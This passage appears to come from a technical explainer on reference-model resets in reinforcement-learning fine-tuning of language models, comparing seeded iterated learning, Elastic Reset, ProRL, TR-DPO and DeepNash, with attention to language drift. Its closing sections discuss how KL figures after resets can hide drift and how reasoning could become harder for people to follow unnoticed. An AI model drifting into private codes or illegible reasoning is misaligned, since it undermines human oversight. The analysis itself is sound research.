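None of these rules keeps a model near its origin, because the sampler changes too. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyzes the simpler case of a KL penalty toward the previous round's policy. In each round, the best policy is the previous one with its probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. After m rounds, the original probabilities have been multiplied by exp(m·r/β) and rescaled, the same result as a single round with a KL penalty of weight β/m toward the original model.

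In the earlier example with three possible answers, training with β = 1 and a fixed reference raises the probability of the highest-reward answer from 1% to 12%, where it stays. If the reference moves after every round, four rounds have the same effect as β = 0.25, and the probability reaches 99%. DPPO drops tokens instead of applying a penalty, so the formula doesn't describe it exactly. But TMAX runs for 500 updates with a sampler that is never more than about four updates old, so after the first few updates, training no longer compares the model with the one it started from.

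## What is gained and lost when the reference is allowed to move?

Moving the reference lets a model keep improving under a penalty that would otherwise hold it back, but each move weakens the tie to the original model. In small translation experiments, two methods that repeatedly renew the learner kept its English close to human translations while its task score rose. Studies of moving references in larger language models have mostly reported higher rewards and benchmark scores, but did not test whether people could still follow what the models wrote.

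### Four procedures and their results

Seeded iterated learning, the remedy that Lu and colleagues tested against language drift, has no KL penalty. A student repeatedly imitates a briefly trained copy of itself:

1. Copy the student and its listener. The student's copy becomes the teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its listener together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Let the teacher write messages for a set of scenarios, and train the student to imitate them, again for a limited number of steps.
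4. Freeze the student while its own listener learns to understand it. Then start again.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student that imitates only briefly should pick up regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions, so a new private usage may disappear before it spreads. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. Imitation has to begin before the teacher has trained for too long, because by then the teacher has already drifted.

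In the translation game, seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Without it, English lost 10.2 points. Continued training on human translations kept English slightly higher than seeded iterated learning did (by up to 1.2 points), but left German 0.9 to 3.6 points lower. Seeded iterated learning made the English more fluent but not more accurate in meaning, and the agents still produced odd text when given rare words.

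Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, moved the learner backward instead. They kept a running average of its parameters, weighted at each update 99% to the previous average and 1% to the learner. At long intervals, they replaced the learner with the average and restarted the average from the original model. They tested this on a newer version of the translation game.

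| Training | German score (task) | English score |
|---|---|---|
| First translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reward and KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Reward and continued training on human translations | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset got nearly all of the German gain without losing any English. The KL penalty did much worse, but it used a separate model of English text as its reference, so it discouraged unusual English more than it discouraged departures from the original translation.

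Seeded iterated learning failed in this study, even after extensive tuning and correspondence with its inventors. The two studies used different networks and training algorithms, which may explain the conflicting results, but the failure still makes the original result less certain.

It is also unclear why Elastic Reset works. By the formula, less than 0.01% of the average comes from weights more than 1,000 updates old, and the resets came 23,000 updates apart. Each reset therefore returned the learner to an average of its recent weights, so smoothing may matter more than any return toward the start. In a second test, where GPT-2 wrote positive movie reviews, Elastic Reset's advantage over an ordinary KL penalty was within the variation between runs.

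*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the chip company Nvidia, describes ProRL, a training recipe that moves the reference forward. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs, with β = 0.0001. When test scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the learner and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates. Their stated reason was that the penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference and can eventually outweigh the reward.

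The final model improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. In the second run, only the reset was new, and scores that had started to fall rose again. Later runs also added new training data, a penalty for answers that never ended, or more attempts at each problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the total improvement came from the resets.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference during preference training. Their method, TR-DPO, either copies the learner into the reference at fixed intervals or blends the two after every update:

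new reference = α · learner + (1 − α) · old reference.

The "soft" version blends the models' parameters, and values of α around 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. With α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference falls below 0.1% after eight updates.

TR-DPO is meant to fix a known problem with DPO, which often makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less probable and so shifts probability to text that nobody evaluated. The paper suggests that this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as training proceeds, and that a newer reference restores the curvature. On a summarization task with GPT-4 as the judge, TR-DPO raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by 8.4% over ordinary DPO. GPT-4 also rated TR-DPO's answers higher than ordinary DPO's at the same KL divergence from the original model.

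### How resets use up the original anchor

Each completed round with the same reward multiplies the model's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), before rescaling, as in agent training with a penalty toward the previous round's policy. After i rounds, the original model's probabilities have been multiplied by exp(i · r/β), so the ideal result is the same as that of one round with a penalty of β/i toward the original model. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.5 have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.05. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 26 such rounds with a β of 0.001, which would be equivalent to one round at a β of about 0.00004 if each round had run to completion.

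The earlier example with three possible answers shows how the tie weakens when β = 1 and the reference moves after every round.

| Round | Probability of the highest-reward answer | KL from the reference used in that round | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.30 nats | 0.30 nats |
| 2 | 59% | 0.67 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 3 | 93% | 0.30 nats | 4.1 nats |
| 4 | 99% | 0.05 nats | 4.5 nats |

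In theory, two answers with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities through every round, so resets alone don't make a private code more likely relative to English if both earn the same reward. But resets do reduce how much more reward the code must earn to become more likely than English. If the original model gives a coded message a billionth of the probability of the English one, the code must earn over 10 points more to overtake it after one round at β = 0.5, but only about 1 point more after ten rounds.

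Resetting the reference can also preserve errors from the previous training round. Suppose two equally good phrasings start at 50% each, and random sampling shifts them to 60% and 40%. A fixed reference keeps pulling them back toward an even split, but a reset makes 60/40 the new reference point. Over many resets, these shifts can accumulate even when both phrasings earn the same reward.

### Why not just weaken the penalty?

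If the ideal results are the same, a developer could skip the resets and use a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model, standing in for people, labeled the comparisons used to train a second reward model, which supplied the reward. The large model also judged the finished summaries.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | TR-DPO | Reinforcement learning, fixed reference | Reinforcement learning, reference resets |
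|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the smallest Pythia model's win rate against existing summaries by 16 points, and it then beat a fixed-reference model almost three times its size. They did not improve the larger Qwen model's win rate. Moving the reference in DPO changed win rates by less than 2 points in either direction, much less than Gorbatovski and colleagues had found on the same task with a larger model.

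For the 1B Pythia model, no constant β worked as well as resetting the reference. In one comparison, the researchers used β = 0.06 with a fixed reference and β = 0.3 with resets, which should be equivalent after five rounds. The two runs reached similar scores on the reward model used in training, but the judge scored the summaries from the run with resets significantly higher. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

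Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the path of training. At the start of each round, the reward climbs quickly and its slope with respect to the model's parameters is steep. If training continues after the reward levels off, the slope becomes gentler and the reward model judges the learner's outputs more accurately. The next round starts from this more reliable region, and the strong penalty keeps the learner near it. Resets thus act as an indirect form of gradient regularization. In line with this, longer rounds gave better results, although rounds of 400 updates took too much computation to be practical.

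The benefit did not consistently carry over to following general instructions. Resets and a fixed reference gave similar win rates for the two smaller Qwen models (17.4% against 16.9%, and 27.1% against 27.6%), and resets did worse for the 3B model (49.2% against 52.8%). When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times with the 1.5B model, resets did better only in the run with the most accurate reward model. If resets mainly protected against errors in the reward, one would expect them to help most when the reward model was weak.

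Huang and colleagues, in their theory of policy optimization, give a different reason that a weak penalty can fail. Training can raise the average reward while making the best answer rarer, an effect they call coverage collapse. Suppose a model gives a good answer 70% of the time (reward 0.9), the best answer 15% of the time (reward 1) and a bad answer 15% of the time (reward 0). The average reward is 0.78. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, each update changes a score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average. This product is 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084 for the good answer and 0.15 × 0.22 = 0.033 for the best one. The good answer's score therefore rises faster, and the best answer loses probability despite its higher reward.

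Training can provably make the best answer so rare that recovery takes exponentially many updates, even when the original model gave it at least one time in six. A penalty for moving away from the original doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow near-perfect performance, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best answer has become rare. Resetting the reference allows each round to have a strong penalty and a nearby target. If every round comes close enough to its target, the model keeps giving the best answer at least half as often as the original did on most questions.

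These guarantees apply to simplified models whose underlying features don't change during training. Coverage collapse doesn't readily explain the summarization result, where the fixed-reference run reached a similar training reward and fell behind only on the judge's score. Both mechanisms could still operate, in different settings.

Resets also help in mathematics. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average score of 46.58 on five tests with a regularly updated reference and 32.96 with a fixed one. By the β/i rule, updating the reference also weakened the overall tie to the original model, so this comparison doesn't show whether a fixed reference with a smaller β would have done as well.

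A newer reference can also protect abilities that the original never had. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a fixed reference helped a model keep the solutions it started with, but was less effective at keeping those it discovered during training. On mathematics problems, the penalty for departing from the reference held back learning and still allowed more forgetting than a method that replayed the model's own successful answers. Replay can therefore help keep new abilities without moving the reference.

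### Moving references in games

In competitive self-play, a moving reference can stop two learners from chasing each other in circles, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors. In matching pennies, a simpler example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used a moving reference to train DeepNash, a program for a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Their method repeats three steps:

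1. Penalize each player for departing from its reference policy, and reward it by the same measure when its opponent departs from theirs.
2. Train both players until they settle. The penalty guarantees that this modified game has a single stable point.
3. Make the policies at that point the new references.

In the matching-pennies example, both references start at 99.9% heads. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the players stop circling and settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads, but the lopsided references keep them away from 50%. Repeating the steps removes this bias, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. The β/i rule doesn't apply here, because each player's reward changes as its opponent learns.

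DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games on an online platform and placed third among the platform's human players. It learned without human games, so it had no human conventions to lose when its reference moved. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, kept its imitation policy fixed throughout self-play because its success depended on cooperating with people. DeepNash's record shows that people found it hard to beat, but not whether it could cooperate with them.

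### What the KL figure means after a reset

Developers often watch the KL divergence from the reference for signs of drift. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few processors, describes a typical failure. The reward rises and the KL divergence climbs without limit, while scores on separate tests fall, usually between updates 100 and 300.

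Verma warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means". If the reference is supposed to tie the model to its original abilities, a refresh weakens that tie, so Verma prefers to keep the original, raise β to at least 0.001, or stop training earlier. Verma considers refreshing about every 100 updates safe only with an algorithm designed for a moving reference, but the same chapter's summary lists refreshing among the fixes without this condition. The guide doesn't support the advice with a controlled comparison.

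The β/i example supports the warning. In the fourth round, the KL from the current reference is only 0.05 nats, the lowest of the four rounds, but the model is 4.5 nats from the original. A developer who saw only the 0.05 figure would conclude that the model had barely changed. Also measuring the distance from the original avoids this mistake, even if training no longer penalizes that distance. Ackermann and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues both measured it in their experiments.

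### Which studies checked the language?

Only the studies of seeded iterated learning and Elastic Reset directly measured whether a model's language stayed close to what people write. Their translation models were small, though Noukhovitch and colleagues also used Elastic Reset to train a technical chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Seeded iterated learning | Overlap with human translations, fluency, and whether a model could find the right picture from the message |
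| Elastic Reset | Overlap with human translations, and how well the model still predicted human movie reviews |
| TR-DPO | GPT-4's preferences, and its ratings of qualities such as coherence and helpfulness |
| Reference resets for summaries | A reward model's preferences |
| ProRL | Scores in mathematics, coding, science, puzzles and following instructions |
| DeepNash | Games won against people and other programs |

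None of the language results is based on human evaluation. GPT-4's coherence ratings are some evidence that TR-DPO's answers remained readable, but they cover only 150 prompts and one model.

The gap matters most for ProRL, which trains long written reasoning. The team tracked response length and noticed when the model began repeating its answers without stopping. But its mathematics tests score final answers, so they would not reveal reasoning that had become harder to follow. If that happened, each reset could have passed the change on to the new reference, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing.
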